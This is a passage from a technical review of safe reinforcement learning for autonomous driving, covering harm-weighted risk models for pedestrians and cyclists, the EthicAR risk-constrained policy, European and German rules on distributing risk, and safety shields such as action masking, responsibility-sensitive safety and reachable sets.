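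Other researchers distinguish between types of road user in the policy's observations. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) trains an emergency-braking controller that weights each road user in its description of the scene: 1.0 for a pedestrian on the road or crossing, 0.75 for a truck, and 0.5 for a car or a pedestrian on the pavement. An earlier version of this representation weighted road users by size, which made pedestrians the least prominent. The truck has a higher weight than a car because it hides more of the scene, not because hitting it is more dangerous. These weights make a pedestrian on the road stand out in the policy's input, but they don't limit how often the car may hit one.

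*SHRED* (2026) also has different reward terms for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but uses them to shape how each type behaves. All three learn to move by reinforcement learning. Pedestrians, for instance, lose points for walking on the road outside a crossing. The reward terms could provide more varied traffic for training an ego vehicle, but they don't set how much protection each type receives.

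Researchers also disagree on whether protection should depend on the type of road user. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) explicitly treats all road users equally and distinguishes between them only by the risk each one faces.

Road-user type can also be too coarse a category. *VLM-VPI* (2026), which interprets pedestrians' behaviour with a model trained on images and text, adjusts its safety factor by age: 1.4 for children, 1.2 for people over 65 and 1.0 for everyone else. A higher factor makes the car respond earlier. Compared with a factor of 1.0 for everyone, dangerous encounters fell from 10 to 4 for children and from 11 to 5 for older people. Raising the children's factor to 1.6 prevented only one more. These counts are small, and the controller isn't a reinforcement-learning policy. The system also failed to detect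 3 in 40 cases with or without the age factors, and a larger factor can't help a pedestrian the system has missed.

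## Weighing participants by expected harm

Designers can weight participants by expected harm instead of deciding by hand how much more a cyclist counts than a car. They estimate how likely each possible collision is and how badly it would injure each person involved, then give equal amounts of expected injury equal weight, whoever suffers them. A pedestrian still gets more protection than a driver, because the same impact injures a pedestrian more severely, but physics and injury records determine the difference, which shrinks when the car slows down.

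The quantity to reduce is each person's **risk**:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

Harm is a number between 0 and 1. If the ego vehicle has a 2% chance of hitting a pedestrian and the harm would be 0.25, the pedestrian's risk is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005.

### From mass and speed to injury

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate harm in two steps. They start with the change in velocity that the impact causes, written Δv. When participant A collides with participant B, the change for A is

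Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

m and v are the masses and speeds, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two participants approach each other. The fraction divides that speed between them in inverse proportion to their masses, so the lighter participant's velocity changes more.

A logistic curve then converts Δv into harm:

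H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability of a serious injury, defined as one rated 3 or higher on the six-level scale that crash researchers use. c_area depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from an NHTSA database of American crashes. They fitted one curve for protected road users, such as the occupants of cars and trucks, and another for pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users. The separate curves matter because Δv reflects a pedestrian's low mass but not the lack of a vehicle body, seat belt and airbag.

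By design, the model leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex. It also does not rank death against lifelong disability, so a broken thigh bone and a death count the same because both are above the threshold for a serious injury.

### Whose harm the cost counts

Each participant in a collision has its own Δv, and a designer who uses the wrong one can make the controller protect cars more than pedestrians. Suppose a 1,500 kg ego vehicle at 10 metres per second hits either a stationary 75 kg pedestrian or a stationary car of its own mass. The harm values use the coefficients that Li and Okhrin list for their learned controller (c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177), with Δv in metres per second and c_area at zero.

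| The ego vehicle hits | Δv of ego vehicle | Δv of the other | Harm to ego occupants | Harm to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Car | 5.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Hitting the car is ten times as bad as hitting the pedestrian if we measure harm by the ego vehicle's velocity change, but hitting the pedestrian is nearly twice as bad if we use the other participant's velocity change.

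BAP-SRL's cost for dangerous proximity uses the ego vehicle's change in velocity (Δv) in a collision. Hitting a cyclist who weighs 95 kg with the bicycle would change the car's velocity by only 0.6 metres per second, so the cost barely reflects the danger to the cyclist. Using the cyclist's Δv instead would correct this and only requires swapping the two masses in the formula.

The coefficients may understate the risk to pedestrians. Monfort and Mueller's impact-speed curve gives a pedestrian struck at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) a risk of serious injury or death of about 25%, four times the 5.9% in the table. Li and Okhrin list only one set of coefficients and don't mention separate curves for protected and unprotected road users. If they applied this set to everyone, their harm estimate accounts for the pedestrian's low mass but not the pedestrian's lack of protection. With 25% in place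 of 5.9%, hitting the pedestrian would be nine times as harmful to the other person as hitting the car, instead of about twice as harmful.

The listed curve also overstates the harm of gentle bumps between cars, because it gives a harm of 1.1% even at zero impact speed.

### Distributing the risk

Once each participant's risk has been estimated, the designer still has to decide how to combine the risks. Geisslinger and colleagues do this in a planner rather than in a driving policy learned by trial and error. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate trajectories, estimates every participant's risk on each one, and carries out the start of the best one. It uses a neural network to predict how the other road users will move.

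The planner uses five principles:

- **Maximum acceptable risk.** The planner rejects a trajectory whose risk is above a threshold unless no better kind of trajectory is available. It would stay behind a cyclist, for example, if overtaking were too risky.
- **Bayes.** It minimises the average risk of all participants, including the ego vehicle.
- **Equality.** It minimises the average difference in risk between pairs of participants.
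- **Maximin.** It minimises the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, regardless of how likely that harm is.
- **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to the risk of participants who brought that risk about.

The weighted sum includes every principle except the threshold, and these principles can conflict. Suppose the ego vehicle can either pass a cyclist closely or move out towards an oncoming car. The numbers in this example are invented.

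| | Pass closely | Swing out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to ego occupants | 0 | 0.3% |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0 | 0.3% |
| Risk to cyclist | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Average risk (Bayes) | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| Average difference (equality) | 0.40% | 0.13% |
| Greatest possible harm (maximin) | 20% | 30% |

The Bayes principle favours passing the cyclist closely, although the cyclist then bears all of the risk. The equality principle favours swinging out. Maximin also favours passing closely, because a head-on collision would be the worst outcome. Since maximin ignores probability, its values are far larger than those of the other two principles, and it would decide nearly every case in an unweighted sum.

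The formula therefore raises the greatest harm to a power γ of at least 1, which shrinks it when γ is above 1. With equal weights, passing closely has the lower total when γ = 1 (20.6% against 30.4%), but swinging out does when γ = 5 (0.61% against 0.63%). The choice between endangering a cyclist and endangering two drivers can therefore depend on γ, and the paper gives no value for it. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open, because they think society should settle them. Harm models still need hand-set numbers, but apply them to principles instead of types of road user, which makes their effects harder to see.

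The responsibility principle is the most contentious. It is partly meant to stop people from exploiting the car's caution by stepping out in front of it. Each participant gets a responsibility r between 0 and just under 1, and the planner subtracts r times that participant's risk from the Bayes term. A participant becomes responsible if they break a traffic rule or could have avoided the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. Motorised road users always carry a small responsibility because their mass and speed create most of the danger, which makes the planner favour pedestrians and cyclists.

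In the published formula, however, the Bayes term divides the total risk by the number of participants, n, but the responsibility term doesn't, so a participant's risk has a net weight of 1/n − r. With four participants and a pedestrian whose r is 0.5, the weight is −0.25, and these two terms together reward the planner for endangering the pedestrian. The paper states that the planner never seeks to do this, so the printed formula is presumably missing a division by n in the responsibility term. With that division, the pedestrian's risk would count half as much as it would without the responsibility term.

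Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the ego vehicle's risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others constructed to be dangerous. The 100 highest risks to vulnerable road users were considerably lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the 100 highest risks to the ego vehicle were similar.

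The collisions that occurred in the simulation gave weaker support. Total harm to vulnerable road users was about the same for the ethical and selfish planners, and there were few accidents to compare. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the ego vehicle.

### A learned policy with a limit on risk

Li and Okhrin used this cost as the constraint for a reinforcement-learning policy called EthicAR. Every tenth of a second, the policy chooses a target speed, a position across the road and a planning time of up to 2 seconds. A conventional planner turns these into a smooth path, and simple controllers follow it. The policy is trained with a Lagrange multiplier, and its memory of recent observations lets it infer how other vehicles are moving.

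The researchers compare three modes, which differ in whose risk counts:

- In **ethical** mode, the cost is 3.33 times the sum of the Bayes, equality and maximin terms. There is no responsibility term.
- In **selfish** mode, the cost is 10 times the average risk that other participants pose to the ego vehicle.
- In **standard** mode, there is no risk cost, only the ordinary reward with its collision penalties. This mode uses a similar learning algorithm without a constraint.

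The risk cost gives vulnerable road users no extra weight, though the researchers note that a designer could add it. The collision penalty in the reward does differ by type of road user, so the controller as a whole isn't neutral between them.

To estimate the probability of a collision, the program predicts where each participant will be and checks whether its outline would overlap the ego vehicle's. If so, it computes

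P = e^(−D²/2)

where D is the distance between the two positions, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. The simple form follows from the chi-squared distribution that the researchers use. At a distance of two units, P is about 14%.

The overlap check saves computing time, but it uses only the average predicted positions. Suppose the program predicts that a pedestrian will pass 10 centimetres from the side of the car, with an uncertainty of half a metre. The true chance of contact is around 40%, but the program sets it to zero because the average outlines don't touch. The cost therefore omits many close passes that an ethical controller should avoid, unless a later prediction shows an overlap.

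Training lasted 1.5 million steps, or about 42 hours of driving, in the simulator MetaDrive, which replayed 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in six American cities. The test used 75 other scenes from the same collection. The table gives the average estimated risk in the test.

| Mode | Cost limit | Risk to ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
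| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical mode with the strictest limit reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard mode. Subtracting the ethical cost from the reward, without a constraint, achieved most of that reduction. It lowered the risk to others to 0.158, which is 60% below the standard mode.

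In Li and Okhrin's figures, a stricter limit lowered the risk only in the ethical mode, although they state that it did so in both modes. In selfish mode, the risk to others rose when the limit fell from 1.0 to 0.75. The same limit also isn't equally strict in the two modes, because each mode measures a different cost.

In one test scene, the ego vehicle follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard policy moves sideways until its path no longer meets the cyclist's, which makes the time to collision infinite, and then squeezes past. EthicAR stays behind the cyclist. In another scene, two cars turn left across each other's paths. The standard policy yields, but so late that the time to collision drops to 0.4 seconds. The researchers picked these scenes to illustrate dilemmas, so they don't show how often the policies behave this way.

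A revised version of the paper, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, appeared in November 2025. Its abstract reports 25 to 45% fewer conflicts than comparable controllers, over two benchmarks and five training runs with different random seeds. Conflict counts are better evidence than estimated risk alone, because the policy was trained to reduce estimated risk.

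### Does protecting others also protect the passengers?

Surprisingly, the ego vehicle was safer in ethical mode than in selfish mode at limits of 0.6 and 0.75. Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving benefits everyone. Some overlap between the ego vehicle's safety and that of others is to be expected, because the probability of a collision is the same for both parties, and a policy that avoids hitting a pedestrian also spares its own passengers the impact. The ethical cost may also give the policy a stronger signal to learn from, since a pedestrian collision in the example above causes nearly five times as much harm to the pedestrian as to the ego occupants.

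But the result doesn't establish that ethical driving is safer for passengers than selfish driving. If the selfish policy had minimised the ego vehicle's risk, no other policy could have achieved a lower risk for that vehicle. The selfish policy only had to meet a cost limit, and training under such a limit doesn't reward a policy for lowering its risk further once it meets the limit.

The result is also inconsistent, because the selfish policy had the lower ego risk at a limit of 1.0. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across the 75 scenes, all three differences exceed three standard errors, so the selection of scenes probably doesn't explain the reversal. Differences between training runs might explain it. The researchers also trained simpler versions of the controller in both modes, which gives seven more comparisons. The ethical version had the higher ego risk in five of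 them and the higher risk to others in five. The researchers attribute this to ineffective training, since only the full controller met its cost limit during training.

A planner gives a cleaner test because it optimises each objective directly. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran a planner in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a motorway. It minimised the ego vehicle's risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the ego vehicle's risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%.

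In one left turn, the selfish planner pulled out before another vehicle reached the junction, while the planners with the other two settings let that vehicle pass. Counting only the others' risk worked worst overall, because it exposed the ego vehicle to much more risk than the average setting did without consistently protecting the others much better.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also estimate risk from each road user's point of view, including how well that person can predict the ego vehicle's movements. When the ego vehicle cuts in from a driver's blind spot, its controller may have little uncertainty about its path, but the move surprises the driver. They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring such asymmetries. The criticism is fair for uncertainty but not for severity, because the 2022 formula calculates a separate Δv for each party. Tolksdorf and colleagues' own figures depend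 on uncertainty levels they set by hand, because good models of what other road users expect don't exist yet.

EthicAR's evaluation has further limits, some of which Li and Okhrin acknowledge. They assume that the car perceives everything around it correctly. They predict the movements of vehicles with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists they add random noise to the recorded future path, which a car on the road would not have. They describe predicting the movements of pedestrians and cyclists as the next step towards real use.

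### Positions on treating types differently

The German government's Ethics Commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. For unavoidable accidents, the rules prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and weighing one victim against another. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. They also prohibit people who take part in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who don't.

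Being on foot is a way of travelling, not a personal feature, so these rules seem to permit a harm model that distinguishes pedestrians from car occupants. The last rule even supports this distinction, because car passengers create much more danger than pedestrians. A model that also used a pedestrian's frailty would be much harder to reconcile with the ban on distinctions by physical constitution. Slowing down earlier for children is easier to defend than choosing whom to hit, because it doesn't require reducing anyone's protection.

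The European Commission's expert group went further in 2020. It recommended that automated vehicles behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists so that these groups get the same protection as other road users. Like Geisslinger and colleagues, the group also treats dilemmas as the extreme case of ordinary risk management. On this view, the ethical decision comes when the car sets its speed and its distance from the kerb, long before any choice between two victims.

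Equal treatment can mean three things: counting each person's risk equally, as EthicAR's Bayes term does; giving everyone the same final level of risk, which is closer to the expert group's recommendation; or ignoring participant types. Ignoring types leaves pedestrians with the most risk. Fully equalising risk isn't sensible either, because a planner could do it by endangering drivers more, without making any pedestrian safer. The equality principle therefore has to be combined with the Bayes principle.

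Critics object that such a car shifts risk to its own passengers, who paid for the car. Geisslinger and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that people want to ride in cars that protect them whatever the consequences for others, which gives manufacturers a reason to build cars that do so. The results of Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest that the shift is small as long as the passengers' risk is counted too. Passengers could still reasonably want to know about an 8% increase in a small risk.

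Braking for a pedestrian can also endanger the driver behind, who had no say in how the ego vehicle was programmed. The controller can include that driver's risk in the total, but the decision then depends on the injury model. Suppose braking hard avoids a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) but creates a 25% chance that the car behind hits the ego vehicle at 3 metres per second. With Li and Okhrin's coefficients, the total risk is 0.55% without braking and 0.62% with it, so the ego vehicle wouldn't brake. With Monfort and Mueller's curve for the pedestrian, the total risk without braking rises to 1.6%, so the ego vehicle would brake. Neither the EthicAR study nor the 2022 planner study reports the risk to following drivers separately, so how much of it such controllers create is an open question.

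Weighing by harm can also penalise people for protecting themselves. If a car had to hit one of two cyclists and its harm model accounted for helmets, it would steer towards the one wearing a helmet. Leaving personal equipment out of the model avoids this but makes the harm estimate less accurate. The same problem remains between vehicles, because the estimated harm is lower for the occupants of a heavier car.

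The problem with discounting the risk to people who break the rules is that the car can't know why they broke them. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that someone who runs into the road carelessly differs from someone running for their life, but they accept the resulting errors as unavoidable. A more cautious designer could set every pedestrian's responsibility to zero and accept that some people will take advantage of the car.

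Some researchers prefer to learn the weights from people's judgements rather than derive them from injury data. The reward in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) gives a weight of 0.7 to a model trained on human preferences and 0.3 to basic safety terms. An optional term deducts 100 points if the car uses pedestrians as obstacles. The paper presents this deduction as large enough to rule out such behaviour under any weighting, but the term is off by default. Learned preferences may match public opinion better than a formula does, but they also reproduce the annotators' prejudices, including any about personal features that the German rules exclude.

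### What the rules require in late 2026

The most specific requirements are in Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. When a risk to life is unavoidable, the driving system must not weigh human lives by personal characteristics. It must not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it. The regulation also calls for manufacturers to consider the vulnerability of road users when designing how the vehicle avoids collisions or reduces their severity. Weighing by harm fits these provisions well, but a purely selfish cost, such as EthicAR's selfish mode, would be hard to reconcile with them.

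The EU also requires new cars, including those with human drivers, to have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists. Since July 2026 this has applied to all newly registered cars, not only new models.

Germany wrote part of its commission's position into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The Act requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above other interests. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

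UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, but only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it has little bearing on intersections. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on a much broader regulation for automated driving systems. UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one would take effect at the end of the year at the earliest.

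The United States has no comprehensive federal rules for automated driving and none on how a car should distribute risk. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules do single out vulnerable road users. In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring manufacturers to report many minor crashes involving driver-assistance systems, but they must still report any in which the car strikes a pedestrian or cyclist. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard, and the government plans to implement the full scheme in 2027.

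None of these rules prescribes a harm formula, a weight for each type of road user or a maximum acceptable risk. A manufacturer in Europe has to consider vulnerability but can choose nearly all the numbers itself.

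## Limits enforced on every action

Penalties, cost limits and harm weights shape the policy during training, but they do not stop the trained policy from choosing a dangerous action. A **shield** is a program that checks every action before the car carries it out and replaces the unsafe ones. Because the shield is separate from the policy, an engineer can say exactly what it checks without understanding the neural network.

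### How a shield works

A typical shield repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.
2. A model works out where every other participant could be at each moment of the next few seconds.
3. The program adds a fallback to the proposed action, usually hard braking to a standstill, and checks whether the whole path stays clear of those places.
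4. If it does, the car carries out the action. If not, the program looks for one that passes, usually the one closest to the proposal.
5. If no action passes, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round.

The last step works because the previous round already checked that fallback. A car that starts in a safe state therefore always has a safe way to stop, as long as other road users do only what the model allows for.

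Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and a pedestrian may step onto a crossing that begins 16 metres ahead. A car at speed v with a reaction time t and a braking rate b needs a distance of

vt + v² / 2b

to stop. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 metres, so the car can still stop in time. But if the next check comes 0.4 seconds later, the car has to be able to stop after those 0.4 seconds too.

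| Acceleration for the next 0.4 s | Distance to standstill, counted from now | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 19.3 m | no |
| 0 | 17.3 m | no |
| −2 m/s² | 15.5 m | yes |
| −4 m/s² | 13.8 m | yes |

If the policy proposes accelerating and the shield can choose any acceleration value, the closest safe action is braking at about 1.5 metres per second squared. None of the four actions would bring the car to the crossing within 0.4 seconds, so a check without the fallback would pass them all. But after accelerating, the car would have 11.8 metres left before the crossing and need 15.1 metres to stop.

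### Removing actions or correcting them

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the program can first check the whole list and remove the unsafe ones, which is called masking. In the example, the policy would have to choose between the two braking actions. With masking during training, the policy also learns by trying only safe actions.

If the policy outputs a continuous value, such as any acceleration between −4 and +2, the program can't test every possible action in advance, so it checks the one the policy chose and, if that is unsafe, replaces it with the nearest safe action. Jiang and colleagues and *Integrated Decision and Control* both add shields of this kind to their trained policies.

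A shield's corrections can mislead a policy that is still learning. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards a pedestrian, the shield brakes instead, and the training program credits the harmless result to the acceleration. The policy then learns that accelerating towards pedestrians is fine. As Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, designers usually deduct points whenever the shield corrects an action. Recording the action the car carried out, rather than the one the policy proposed, also helps.

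### Checks based on a prediction

The simplest model in step 2 predicts one path for each participant and adds a margin for error. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, used this model for turns at intersections without signs or lights. Their program assumes every other car keeps its current speed. It starts with a margin of 2 metres for detection errors and widens it with each predicted step, using a curve fitted to recorded prediction errors. The policy can wait or set off at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared. The program masks any start on which the ego vehicle's predicted position would overlap another car's before the turn is complete.

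The researchers trained two policies in the simulator SUMO for 20,000 attempts each. One earned points for not making other drivers brake, and the other for keeping its distance. The researchers report no collisions while training the distance-keeping policy, and the car it controlled never came closer than 4 metres to another car. That policy learned to leave larger gaps when traffic was light and to take the first safe gap when it was dense. The researchers also ran it on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, but give no collision or distance figures for that test.

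One comparison policy chose randomly among the permitted actions, and the other followed a fixed rule with wider margins. Both used the same predictions, so the experiment shows that learning improved the driving within the mask, but it does not show how many collisions the mask prevented.

Isele and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability that another car leaves its margin:

p ≤ 1 / (2κ²)

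κ is the size of the margin in standard deviations of the random error. The formula holds for any symmetrical distribution of errors, so the true probability is usually much lower. In their example, the margin is 15 metres, the random error has a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the other driver moves 8 metres away from the danger. The random error would have to exceed 23 metres, or 7.7 standard deviations, so p is at most 0.9%. But if the driver moved 8 metres the wrong way, only 7 metres of margin would remain and the limit would rise to 9%. The guarantee therefore depends on other drivers trying to avoid a crash, and Isele and colleagues say openly that they assume nobody behaves adversarially.

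Assuming constant speed is a poor way to predict where pedestrians will go. Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, trained a neural network to predict where each pedestrian will be half a second later. If the chosen action would bring the ego vehicle within half a metre of any pedestrian's predicted path, the vehicle brakes fully instead. They tested this on left turns in CARLA, starting with 5 to 30 pedestrians and adding five more every ten seconds. The noise in each pedestrian's measured position had a standard deviation of 1 metre.

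Over 200 episodes at the training intersection and 200 at another one, the policy without the check hit a pedestrian in 6% and 7% of episodes. With the check there were no collisions at either. CARLA's own rule-based driver had a collision in more than 60%, so it is a very weak comparison. The improvement over the unchecked policy is too large to be chance, but no collisions in 200 episodes still leaves a true rate of up to about 1.5% plausible. (As a rule of thumb, if n independent tests produce no collision, the true rate is probably below 3/n.)

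The half-second prediction also works only at low speed. The policy averaged a little over 3 metres per second, and a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops from that speed in about half a second. From the 10 metres per second that the simulation allowed, it would need 1.7 seconds, so the check would often detect the pedestrian too late. Mokhtari and Wagner warn that their model of pedestrian movement may not cover a child darting into the street.

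### Calculating the probability of a collision

The program can calculate how likely a collision is by considering every movement that its model allows, rather than one predicted path. **Model checking**, a technique from software verification, does this for a written requirement. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a left turn with one other car and one pedestrian. The probability that no collision happens before the ego vehicle completes the turn must be above 0.9999.

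The program divides positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 2 metres per second, or 1 for pedestrians. For every state s and action a, it then calculates the highest achievable probability of meeting the requirement:

P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × max P(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. P is 1 once the turn is complete and 0 after a collision. The program repeats the calculation until the values converge. If an action has a 0.02% chance of causing a collision and otherwise leads to a state where P is 1, its value is 0.9998 and the program masks it.

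In the model, the pedestrian walks along one of three crossings at a speed chosen randomly at each step from 0, 1 or 2 metres per second. The car follows a model of a rule-abiding driver, with its acceleration randomly altered by up to 1 metre per second squared. When no action reaches the threshold, the ego vehicle brakes hard, which Bouton and colleagues consider always safe in this scenario.

They ran 10,000 simulations for each policy and report these collision rates:

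| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.05% | 2.18% | 3.62% |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 0.63% | 0.20% | 0.96% |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the mask | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with the penalty is fair because the researchers tried several penalty sizes. With the largest, five times the reward for completing the turn, the vehicle never left its starting position. Choosing actions at random with the mask in place caused no collisions, which shows that the mask alone prevents them.

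The guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests, however. P(s, a) is calculated as if the car always takes the safest available action after this one, but the learned policy could instead take a small risk at every step. Over an average turn of 28 steps, these risks could add up to about 0.28%, well above the intended 0.01%. There were no collisions in 10,000 runs, which suggests that the true rate is below 0.03%. The risks therefore probably didn't add up this way, but the test is too small to confirm 0.01%.

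The program can also permit an action that is unsafe when the car and the pedestrian are considered together. The full problem has 204 × 793 × 145, or about 23 million, combinations of states. To avoid that calculation, Bouton and colleagues solved the car and pedestrian problems separately and permitted only actions that pass both. But an action may pass the pedestrian problem because the ego vehicle can still stop, and the car problem because it can still accelerate out of the way, even though it can't do both.

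The simulated pedestrian and driver also followed the model that the program used for its calculation, so the experiment tests the mathematics but not whether real people behave like the model.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

**Responsibility-sensitive safety** replaces probabilities with formulas for safe distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who had argued against relying on large collision penalties, proposed it in 2017. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the minimum distance is

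d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, w the speed of the car in front, ρ the reaction time and a the most the ego vehicle might accelerate before it reacts. The ego vehicle then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If both travel at 10 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8, the distance is 9.1 metres. Whatever the car in front does within these limits, the ego vehicle won't run into it from behind.

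Intersections need a different rule because paths cross. In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller require the ego vehicle to be able to stop before each area where paths cross or pass safely. For a pedestrian crossing, passing safely means that the ego vehicle can leave the area at least half a second before any pedestrian could enter it. Their controller learns its driving style from recorded human drivers instead of by trial and error, but a shield could use the same conditions.

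Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.8 metres long and is travelling at 5 metres per second, 5 metres from a 4-metre-wide crossing. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it clears the crossing in 2.0 seconds. With the extra half second, it cannot pass if anybody could reach the crossing within 2.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues assume that a pedestrian can instantly reach 5.02 metres per second, so the nearest pedestrian has to be at least 12.4 metres away. If a pedestrian's top speed were 2 metres per second, 5 metres would be enough.

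In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues used responsibility-sensitive safety formulas to correct a learned policy at a simulated junction without signs, where drivers give way to traffic from the right. The policy chooses between driving at 5 metres per second, creeping at 1 and braking. If the formulas indicate danger and the policy hasn't chosen to brake, a shield brakes instead. All other road users are vehicles that obey the priority rule. The researchers tested each version in 2,000 episodes.

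| Version | Collisions | Failed to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy | 10.9% | 33.3% |
| With a reward for giving way | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for dangerous states | 11.7% | 28.2% |
| The same, with the shield instead of the penalty | 0% | 4.5% |
| With both penalty and shield | 0% | 2.6% |

Adding the penalty without the shield quadrupled the collision rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, a car that had already crossed the stop line would lose points for every step it spent in danger, so the policy drove on to escape the penalty instead of waiting for the other vehicle. This training result is evidence of a weakness in near-miss penalties that is otherwise only inferred from their formulas. The same penalty did no harm when the shield could brake.

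The test was fairly easy for a shield, because a car at 5 metres per second stops within about 5 metres. Braking isn't always safe at an intersection, because a car that stops halfway across blocks crossing traffic, and an oncoming driver may not be able to stop. For this reason, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, class one responsibility-sensitive shield for intersections as giving no formal guarantee.

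### Reachable sets

A **reachable set** contains every position, likely or not, that a road user could occupy at a given moment without exceeding certain limits, such as a maximum acceleration. If the ego vehicle's path avoids all these sets and ends in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely, it cannot cause a collision as long as other road users stay within the limits. Such an end state is called invariably safe, and a simple example is a car stopped outside the junction.

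Krasowski and colleagues used reachable sets to mask a policy's actions. The policy chooses among 63 combinations of lane changes, turns and seven accelerations. Every 0.4 seconds, the program plans a path for each combination and adds one of two fallbacks. The car either brakes to a standstill or, to avoid stopping halfway across an intersection, accelerates until it has left the intersection and then brakes. The program assumes that no vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 8 metres per second squared.

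One part of the check covers distances to vehicles in the current lane and in any lane the ego vehicle is moving into. The other keeps the ego vehicle out of any area of the intersection while another vehicle could be there. The researchers trained and tested the policy on nearly 5,000 short scenes recorded by drones at three intersections in Aachen, Germany. They removed one vehicle from each scene and let the policy drive in its place. The table shows collisions caused by the ego vehicle in the test scenes and the share of scenes in which it reached its goal.

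| Check | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstrasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1%, 65.9% | 7.2%, 44.4% | 1.4%, 75.0% |
| Lanes only | 1.9%, 75.8% | 4.6%, 54.6% | 2.4%, 71.2% |
| Intersection only | 4.5%, 43.3% | 4.9%, 30.4% | 2.4%, 51.7% |
| Both | 0%, 29.9% | 0%, 25.3% | 0%, 28.8% |

Only the complete check prevented every collision caused by the ego vehicle, but with it the car reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes. Some of the improvement probably comes from the car not entering the intersection. The researchers left out a fourth, more complex intersection because the shielded car mostly stopped there. They also removed all pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings, which made the problem easier.

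Krasowski and colleagues blame the low success rate mainly on cautious settings. They suggest using a better fallback planner and adding more traffic rules to the prediction, so that it no longer has to allow for cars that must give way. Checking lanes alone helped the car reach its goal more often at two of the three intersections, which suggests that a mask can also make learning easier.

Wang and Althoff correct continuous actions instead of masking a list. Their policy proposes a series of control inputs for the next 2 seconds, and the program looks for the safe series closest to it:

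minimise the sum of |u − u_RL|² over all time steps

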